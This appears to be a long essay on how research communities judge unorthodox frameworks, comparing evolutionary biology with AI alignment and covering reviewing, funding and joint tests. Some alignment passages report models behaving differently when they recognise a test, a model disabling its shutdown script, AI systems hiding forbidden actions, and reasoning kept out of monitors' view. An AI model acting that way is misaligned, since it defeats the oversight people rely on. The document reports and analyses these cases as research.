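Biologists tended to keep the parts of a framework that produced new results, not just new descriptions of known ones. They accepted that mutations arise in starving bacteria but rejected the idea that the bacteria direct them. They also kept the models of ecological inheritance and the evidence that induced traits can become fixed, while the larger claims about whether organisms steer evolution and how often induced traits become fixed remain open. Michael Levin's two-headed flatworms are just as interesting to people who dislike the language of agency, so a framework's results and its concepts should be judged separately.

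How fairly proponents described existing evidence and views mattered less to the outcome. Donald Williamson's larval transfer hypothesis would have failed even if he had described the earlier DNA tests correctly. Unfair descriptions mainly wasted time, as when supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis tested "traditional" expectations that many traditional biologists did not hold.

An advocate's credentials were a poor guide to whether an idea was right. Lynn Margulis was right about organelles and apparently wrong about flagella in the same paper. Interpretability researchers have also argued about the influence of reputation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. A commenter who had long doubted that goal urged the field to reflect on its "genius worship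 culture", given how many years the approach had dominated. It is hard to say how much reputation mattered, but about seven years passed before anyone reported the problem with the famous car-and-dog circuit.

A paper's tone was no better a guide to whether its framework was promising. John Cairns and his co-authors only suggested that bacteria might choose their mutations, and they were wrong. Cammarata announced in a title that neural networks "are already clean", but other researchers could start checking that claim within weeks.

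Early rejection is also weak evidence, though people often cite Margulis's rejected paper as if it favoured later outsiders. Suppose that one radical paper in 100 is correct, and that journals reject 95% of the wrong ones and 80% of the correct ones. A rejected paper then has a 0.84% chance of being correct, slightly below the 1% chance it had before review. Rejection would count in an author's favour only if journals rejected correct papers more often than wrong ones.

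### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who scores these cases today already knows how most of the biological ones ended, so it is easy to remember a prediction as sharp if it later came true. Four verdicts placed at random among the nine biological frameworks would land on exactly those four once in 126 times, but this figure means little when the scorer already knows the outcomes. The match is also partly true by definition, since people can hardly settle a claim they cannot test. Nobody has a list of the clear, testable proposals that biologists ignored.

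Scoring each framework at the date of its proposal tests whether the table could have picked winners. In 1967 biologists had no practical way to compare the genes of chloroplasts and cyanobacteria, so Margulis's best idea would have scored "no" for both measurement and results. Larval transfer in 2009 would have scored "yes" for measurement, because the data were already public. A funder who used the table would have chosen the false claim over the true one, because the false claim looked more testable at the start.

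The alignment frameworks allow a fairer test of the criteria, because nobody knows yet how the frameworks will turn out. Scoring them now and looking again in five years would show whether the criteria predict anything.

### Did the slow ideas need protection?

A second objection is that a strict demand for predictions would have ruled out ideas that needed time. Plasticity-first evolution went 120 years without a full set of tests, and Kepler's work on the sun-centred system came more than sixty years after it was proposed.

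Only some of these delays were unavoidable. Nicholas Levis found predictions for plasticity-first evolution in a book from 2003, so somebody could have collected them years earlier. Kevin Laland looked for a test of niche construction theory because sceptics doubted that one existed. In both cases, the demand for predictions helped develop the idea.

The objection still holds against any rule that requires a framework to succeed before work on it begins. The answer is to set different requirements at different stages.

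Supporters don't need results yet to justify pursuing a framework, but they should be able to name a result that would count against it and a next step towards looking for that result, at a cost in proportion to what they might learn. The claim about organelles would have met this standard in 1967. Larval transfer would have failed it in 2009 because researchers had little left to learn from its test. The standard should also rise with the budget. A student can spend a summer on an idea that has no test yet, but a grant of several million pounds should pay for a test.

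To be accepted, a framework must make a prediction that distinguishes it from its rivals and comes true, and people with no stake in the framework must be able to get the same result. Singular learning theory is close to meeting this standard as a way to measure small networks. A striking example is not enough, because a rival account may explain it equally well. The spadefoot toads are the clearest case of this.

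Foundational status requires much more. Opponents of the framework should find that they can't do their own work as well without its concepts, even after trying to add its findings to the old concepts. None of the frameworks in the table has met this standard, and even the adopted one didn't change the foundations of evolutionary theory. Supporters of most frameworks that claim to be foundational should therefore expect a smaller success, and they could ask researchers to pursue the framework without asking the whole field to adopt it as its foundation.

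### Alignment has no theory to absorb a challenger

Biologists could absorb niche construction because they had equations they could add it to. Alignment researchers have no comparable body of theory, so a useful finding may become one more technique that some groups use and others ignore. It is also easier to claim that a framework is foundational when there is no established theory for it to overturn.

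The criterion of fairness therefore has to change. Alignment has no single existing theory for a supporter of a new framework to describe, but the supporter can say what kind of AI system the framework is about, what counts as good behaviour, and which rival approaches assume otherwise. Softmax, for instance, means something different by "aligned" than a company that wants its model to follow instructions, so a result that is a success for one may be irrelevant to the other.

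Researchers also disagree about how far evidence from today's systems applies to much more capable ones. Views range from treating success with current models as good evidence about later ones to treating it as no evidence at all. A discriminating prediction can come true without reducing this disagreement, so supporters of a framework should say in advance how far they expect a result to apply to more capable systems.

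### A subject that changes every year

AI models change so quickly that a correct finding can go out of date, whereas a spadefoot tadpole eats shrimp in much the same way as it did a century ago. Somebody who called the neurons in the last layer of Cammarata's image model unreadable in 2019 was right about the network of the time, but ordinary design improvements later made that layer readable.

Measurements can also go out of date. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Repeating the original measurement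 would have given the same misleading result each time. Alignment researchers therefore need to keep checking that a test still measures what it used to, which biologists who work with tadpoles rarely have to do.

However, experiments are easier to run in alignment, where researchers can sometimes test two explanations by editing a prompt. Biologists can seldom distinguish two evolutionary histories so easily. Nanda's team studied a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and learned that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. It may have been trying to stay on, or it may have been confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added a statement that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time, which supports the second explanation for that model in that setting.

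### Reasoning about systems that do not exist yet

The AI systems that worry alignment researchers most may be far more capable than any present model, and nobody can experiment on them. Engineers normally try a design, see how it fails and improve it, but after the first serious failure of a sufficiently dangerous system, they might not get another chance. Experiments on current models are still useful, but researchers need a further argument to apply the results to future models.

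They have therefore turned to reasoning that doesn't require a working system, some of which resembles arguments in theoretical computer science. One kind covers most goals rather than a particular one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help with a very wide range of goals, so many intelligent systems would probably seek both. Alex Turner and colleagues formalized this argument by rearranging which outcomes a goal rewards and counting how often the best plan stays the same.

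Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and reach any one of three other outcomes, and the four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so in the other 18 the best plan is to stay on. The mathematics is sound, but the count treats every order as equally likely. Training doesn't choose goals that way, and developers may be able to aim for one of the six orders that favor shutdown. The result is a good reason to investigate shutdown, but it isn't enough to predict what a particular model will do.

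Another kind of argument shows that an approach is not enough on its own. For example, computer scientists have proved that certain techniques cannot settle the P versus NP problem alone. This saves time because researchers know that a proposed proof relying on those techniques needs something more. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is useful in the same way for assessing two of the unorthodox frameworks. According to the thesis, a system's competence does not determine its goals, with some exceptions. Softmax expects smarter agents to be better at staying aligned, and Levin's group links growing intelligence to growing care. Both have to explain what makes a smarter agent care about other people's interests, since intelligence alone may not.

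Researchers can also argue from an easier problem to a harder one. If an AI system that optimises an imperfect measure of people's values tends to go wrong even when those values are fixed, it should do no better when they keep changing. This argument is relevant to Softmax's wish for continual alignment, but it works only if changing values make the problem harder, which is debatable.

### Which alignment research can anyone evaluate?

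In a 2025 essay on using AI to do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can tell whether it is good:

- Sometimes a single number measures progress, such as how accurately a model predicts text.
- In ordinary science, people have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and what it means, but further experiments and mathematics keep correcting them.
- In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much forecasting, people can only think and argue.

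Carlsmith puts much alignment research in the middle group and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, because people have a strong record of evaluating research in physics and biology. Their record is much weaker for conceptual research, where disagreements last. Theories of agency, overall safety strategies and descriptions of how AI might cause a catastrophe are mostly conceptual, at least at first. Alignment experts disagree about which existing work is good, so it is also hard to say whose judgement an automated researcher should match.

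This division explains much of the difference between the alignment frameworks in the table. Singular learning theory and the neuron dispute are mostly ordinary science, so critics could answer them with measurements. The care-based account is still conceptual, and organic alignment is largely so. But work can move between the groups. Carlsmith points out that better models have made it possible to test some ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical. Supporters of a conceptual framework can therefore help it a lot by looking for the first part that they could test on a current model.

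A number alone is not enough, however. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's activity into more readable features. They improved scores for how accurately these networks reconstructed the activity, but did not know what a given score meant for understanding a model. They learned more by testing a prediction that could fail, namely that a classifier built on readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. It mostly did not. The team gave the method a lower priority, but kept it for discovering unexpected things inside models, which it still did well.

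Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. People rely more on the process when they can't check the work directly. This complicates the evidence about credentials, because reputation will have the most influence in conceptual research, where there is the least empirical evidence to correct it. AI systems may make the problem worse. Carlsmith worries that a model could produce research that appeals to its evaluators' existing views, or research they don't know how to assess. If models can write plausible new frameworks quickly, researchers will need to ask for a test before they give each one much attention.

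Carlsmith still expects conceptual work to be necessary for safe superintelligence, but he cautiously hopes that mostly empirical research can first produce AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers. Those systems could then run large numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the remaining work. If this is right, unorthodox frameworks that come with experiments should take priority for now, though this is mainly a judgment about which work to do first.

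### The case for an 18-month horizon

Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have begun to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Somebody has to find out why, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside the model.

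Work on this timescale can produce useful results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. An accurate rebuild suggests that the description contained useful information. The training did not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented that it was in a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers released the code and trained versions for open models, so outsiders can try the method.

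Short horizons also help researchers give up on ideas that aren't working. Nanda and colleagues try to find a good sign within two weeks that a direction is working, and drop it if there is none. They think many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas, and that curiosity-driven science is so appealing that it attracts more people than its value justifies.

Whether that reasoning extends to foundational work depends largely on how much time is left before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose a foundational programme would take ten years, have a 10% chance of success, and be worth 100 units if it succeeded in time. A short project has a 50% chance of producing something worth 5 units, so its expected value is 2.5. The foundational programme's expected value is 10 multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time, so it is the better choice only if that chance is above 25%. If the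 breakthrough would be worth 1,000 units, the chance only has to be above 2.5%. People who disagree about the horizon may agree on every fact about the research and differ only on how likely it is to finish in time and how much a breakthrough would be worth. AI could also shorten the ten years by doing much of the work.

### The case against it

A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that nobody could have predicted the effects of the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin, the commenter said, would have struggled to say how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. The commenter also argued that researchers who only take on what they can finish soon will stop trying to understand intelligence. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true. They report disagreement within the team and want some fraction of the field to do open-ended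 science.

However, the examples of Newton and Darwin have the same limitation as Margulis's rejected paper. We remember the curious people who succeeded, but there is no comparable record of those who worked for ten years and produced nothing. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that small improvements will be enough for systems very different from today's.

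Short horizons also risk favouring whatever is easy to measure on current models. Nanda's team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models that openly state their intention to lie, then fail on one that deceives strategically. A field that relied only on such tests could make steady progress on the wrong problem. Foundational work is supposed to catch such mistakes, but nobody will do it if everyone is working on the next release.

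The horizon makes more sense as a deadline for the next informative result than for the final benefit. A theory of agency may take twenty years to complete, but its supporters could produce a proof, a counterexample or a failed prediction within 18 months. Sumio Watanabe's mathematics was more than a decade old when researchers used it in small experiments to change which rule a network learned. Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if it verifiably worked, and they accept a test of understanding, even one with no obvious connection to safety.

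The right deadline also depends on who is doing the work. Anthropic's team can look inside unreleased models and has incidents to investigate, so it would be strange if the team left those problems to others. A university group without that access loses less by working on a question that takes longer to answer. Even Anthropic's team still does basic science. Alongside the urgent work, Lindsey lists research on how models think and generalise.

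## Review, funding and joint tests: habits that alignment institutions could adopt

A team can set its own deadlines, but most people with an unusual framework also depend on grant reviewers, journal editors and website moderators. The best evidence on how these gatekeepers treat new ideas comes from medicine.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers to score 150 short proposals on a ten-point scale. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without seeing the applicants' names, for a total of 2,130 scores. A proposal counted as more novel if it combined medical keywords that earlier papers had not combined.

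The predicted score for proposals at the most novel end of the scale was 2.7 points lower than for those at the least novel end, a gap slightly larger than the standard deviation of all the scores. Innovation Growth Lab, summarising a 2012 version of the study, reports that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. The penalty fell almost entirely on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

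This finding is tentative. Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty, so they had to compare proposals that were similar in topic, presentation and the author's record. They had the information to do this for only 689 of the scores. Without these adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They also could not rule out that highly novel projects have worse prospects.

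Their result about expertise is stronger because it rests on the random assignment. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research, probably because specialists notice more faults. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. If only the closest experts had judged each proposal, its rank would have changed by about 32 places on average.

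An alignment framework built on singular learning theory or developmental biology will have few expert reviewers within the alignment field. Reviewers may score it generously because they miss its faults, or harshly because it is unfamiliar, and the funder cannot tell which from the score. A funder could at least assign every proposal a similar mix of specialist and generalist reviewers.

### When a leading scientist dies

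Outsiders may also stay away from a subject without anyone rejecting them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and matched them with 31,142 subfields whose leading scientists had survived.

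After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Former co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. The newcomers came mostly from other fields and drew on different earlier work. Their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

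Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to exclude outsiders, who seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Some evidence suggested that outsiders entered the field more slowly where the dead scientist's collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

A subfield can attract newcomers after its leader dies even if the leader was right, and citations to the newcomers' work don't show that it is correct. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Alignment is much younger than biomedicine, and a few companies employ many of its best-known researchers. Still, the study gives funders a reason to seek out people from other fields, who may never apply if they expect to have to argue with alignment's most famous researchers.

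### Can a community share results too quickly?

Researchers can abandon a good idea even if nobody is biased or intimidated. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example in which four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They know the old treatment well, so only work on the new one produces useful evidence. Each researcher works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better.

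The four researchers initially put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so the two above 50% try it. The treatment is better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The chance that both get such a result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If all four see both results, Bayes' theorem lowers their estimates to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody then works on the new treatment, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of the results, their estimate would have been about 56%, and they would have continued the work.

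Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In some groups everyone saw everyone else's results, and in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer.

The main criticism is that limited communication helps only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. A researcher who tried the new treatment on 1,000 patients would typically measure a success rate about 1.6 percentage points from the true one, sixteen times the difference between the treatments. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with differences of up to 20 percentage points, up to 6,000 trials per round and up to 100 researchers.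 Limited communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the treatments, and otherwise it just slowed the researchers down.

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that methods for maintaining several approaches can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment with people that suggests a compromise. Group members saw each other's solutions all the time, never, or every third round. Seeing them every third round worked best, because people explored on their own but could still copy a good answer.

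Parts of alignment research probably meet Zollman's conditions. Few people work on any one theory of agency, and the evidence for or against it is usually weak. Research that measures neurons does not meet them, because researchers can collect millions of examples. But even where the conditions hold, keeping results secret would be a poor solution. The four medical researchers went wrong because they all stopped working on the new treatment. A funder can prevent this by publishing the discouraging results and paying one group to try again.

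### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

In the 2014 paper on niche construction, opponents worked together to list their disagreements. The Cogitate Consortium went further and had opponents agree on an experiment. According to COGITATE, the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported this work. It shares a founder with the foundation that paid for tests of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis.

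The experiment compared two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, a process in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central role.

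Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions...*, two years before the full results appeared. Supporters of both theories helped choose the predictions and agreed in advance what would count as failure. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the outcome. The team showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull.

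| Question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Passed: activity at the back of the brain revealed both the kind of image and its orientation | Mixed: prefrontal activity revealed the kind of image, but little or nothing about its orientation |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Passed: some activity at the back lasted as long as the image, though information about orientation faded | Failed: the predicted burst came when the image appeared, but not when it vanished |
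| Which areas synchronise? | Failed: synchrony at the back was brief, not sustained | Failed on the agreed measure, though a later exploratory analysis found the predicted link |

GNWT's failure on the second question is the most convincing. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded a burst at both the beginning and the end. Ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain did, so the method could detect the pattern. IIT's failure on synchrony is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

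Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They acknowledged that each theory has a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test directly, and that its supporters could keep the core and change their claims about the brain, as Lakatos would have expected. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* similarly argues that all three predictions were new but peripheral to the theories.

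*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is about measurement. Some rival theories also predict that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what people see, so a result there counts for or against those theories as well as GNWT.

The joint test still gave each side a problem to solve. Supporters of GNWT now have to explain how the brain registers that an image has gone, and supporters of IIT have to find the missing synchrony or explain why it isn't needed. The test did not establish which theory is closer to the truth, or whether either is. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) continues the work with a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include leading supporters of IIT.

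In 2023, after the first results became public, more than 100 academics signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that journalists were describing IIT as well tested when the experiments had not tested its core. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assessed the charge and looked for lessons for the field.

The signatories were right that the theory's core is hard to test directly, but so is GNWT's, so this complaint cannot justify labelling only one of the theories. The accusation, like the "post-truth" charge against supporters of niche construction, gave the two sides less to work on than the joint paper did.

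### More papers than anyone can read

Few frameworks will get a test on that scale, and AI has made it much easier to write up new ones. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more papers with little in them. In October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). A limit per person does little if the number of submitters keeps growing, and *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

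The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also tried to check that authors understand their own papers. Under the rules in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. By November the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice the earlier level, so the rules had not reduced the reviewers' workload. The videos may still help reviewers spot authors who cannot explain their results.

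Much alignment research first appears on the forum LessWrong, whose moderators set out a policy on AI-assisted writing in March 2025. Under that policy, authors should spend at least a minute on every 50 words, as a rough guide, and leave out anything they have not verified or do not understand. A LessWrong post from the same year, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, advises authors to have a fresh AI model criticise the idea, and then to state a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. This is good advice, but a sincere author can follow all of it and still be wrong.

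Mathematicians have a much better filter. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, regardless of whether a professor, an amateur or an AI system wrote it. Hardly anyone could read all 600,000 lines of the startup Resolution's proof about singularities, but mathematicians only need to run the checker and confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

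Most conceptual claims in alignment have no such check. For example, Softmax expects smarter agents to be better at staying aligned. Nobody could prove this in Lean without first defining "smarter" and "aligned" mathematically, and critics could accept the proof but reject the definitions.

When sound work is rare and there is no automatic check, most of the work that even a good reviewer passes will be unsound. For example, if a funder receives 500 proposals and 1% are sound, a reviewer who passes 80% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones will pass about 4 sound proposals and 25 unsound ones.

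| | Submitted | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 | 4 |
| Unsound | 495 | about 25 |
| Total | 500 | about 29 |

Only about one in seven of the proposals that pass is sound. If AI helps people write another 500 unsound proposals, the number that pass will rise to about 54, but still only 4 will be sound. A second reviewer who is equally good and makes independent mistakes would cut the original 29 to 4 or 5, about 3 of them sound. But reviewers with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

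### Five habits and their costs

The easiest improvement is to ask for a short claim and a result that would count against it. Suppose that checking for these takes ten minutes per proposal and removes half of the unsound proposals and a tenth of the sound ones. If a full review takes two hours, the total time for 500 proposals falls from 1,000 hours to about 590. About 16 proposals then pass the full review, and between 3 and 4 of them are sound. The sound proposals that the check removes are probably early conceptual work, so a funder who wants such work should accept a plan for finding a test instead. Reviewers also have to search for earlier results from the same test. Such a search would have stopped Donald Williamson's paper on caterpillars.

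Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety through a 2025 request for proposals. Applicants began with an outline of no more than 300 words. This saves everyone time, but applicants can write an outline that short without stating what would count against their idea.

Small staged grants let a funder learn more before spending much. A funder could give £10,000 to each of the 29 proposals that passed the original review, and a further £200,000 to those whose first test goes well. If three of the four sound projects and five of the 25 unsound ones reach the second stage, the funder spends £1.89 million, or £630,000 for each sound project that reaches it. Giving all 29 proposals £200,000 would cost £5.8 million, or £1.45 million for each sound project.

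This saving means losing the fourth sound project, which may only have needed more time. Testing Lynn Margulis's idea about mitochondria and chloroplasts required a method of comparing genes that was not yet available, so a one-year test would have shown little. Small grants are also hard to live on, so they suit people who already have a salary. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, offers between £50,000 and £1 million, a range wide enough to start small and add money later.

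Joint tests take time and need both sides to be willing, but they are worthwhile when a framework has serious supporters, serious critics and a disagreement that data could reduce. The dispute over neurons in language models would be a good first case. Nick Cammarata and the critics could agree how closely two jobs must be related to count as one, then have people who don't know the purpose of the study label the same random sample of neurons. Unlike the Cogitate study, this would need no patients or brain scanners. The two sides should also agree beforehand what a failed prediction would mean for the main claim, since readers of the Cogitate results still disagree about that.

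Publishing reasons for rejection would also create a good record of the ideas a field turned down, which nobody has now. Researchers could go back after ten years and see which rejections were mistakes, and applicants could find out whether reviewers had found an error or just disliked the topic. Writing a few sentences on each of the 471 rejected proposals, at ten minutes each, would take about 79 hours. Reviewers might write more cautiously, and some applicants would not want their failures made public, so funders should let them stay anonymous. ICLR, a machine-learning conference that receives many alignment papers, already publishes reviews of the papers it rejects.

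Funders could reserve a share of their money, perhaps a tenth, for unusual work. Open Philanthropy's request for proposals listed "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence among its 21 research areas. Naming a category encourages people to apply, but reviewers can still give all the money to safer projects. A reserved share would prevent that, and would also pay for a group to keep working on an idea after its first bad result, the kind of group Zollman's four researchers needed.

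Reserving money for unusual proposals would fund some that scored lower, and the reviewers may have been right about them. Applicants would also learn to describe ordinary work as unusual. To find out whether the money was well spent, a funder could draw lots among the unusual proposals that pass a basic check, so that the panel doesn't just pick the most conventional ones. It could then compare the winners' results after five years with those of projects that won ordinary grants. If the winners do about as well, reviewers have probably been too hard on novelty. If they do much worse, the funder should reserve less.
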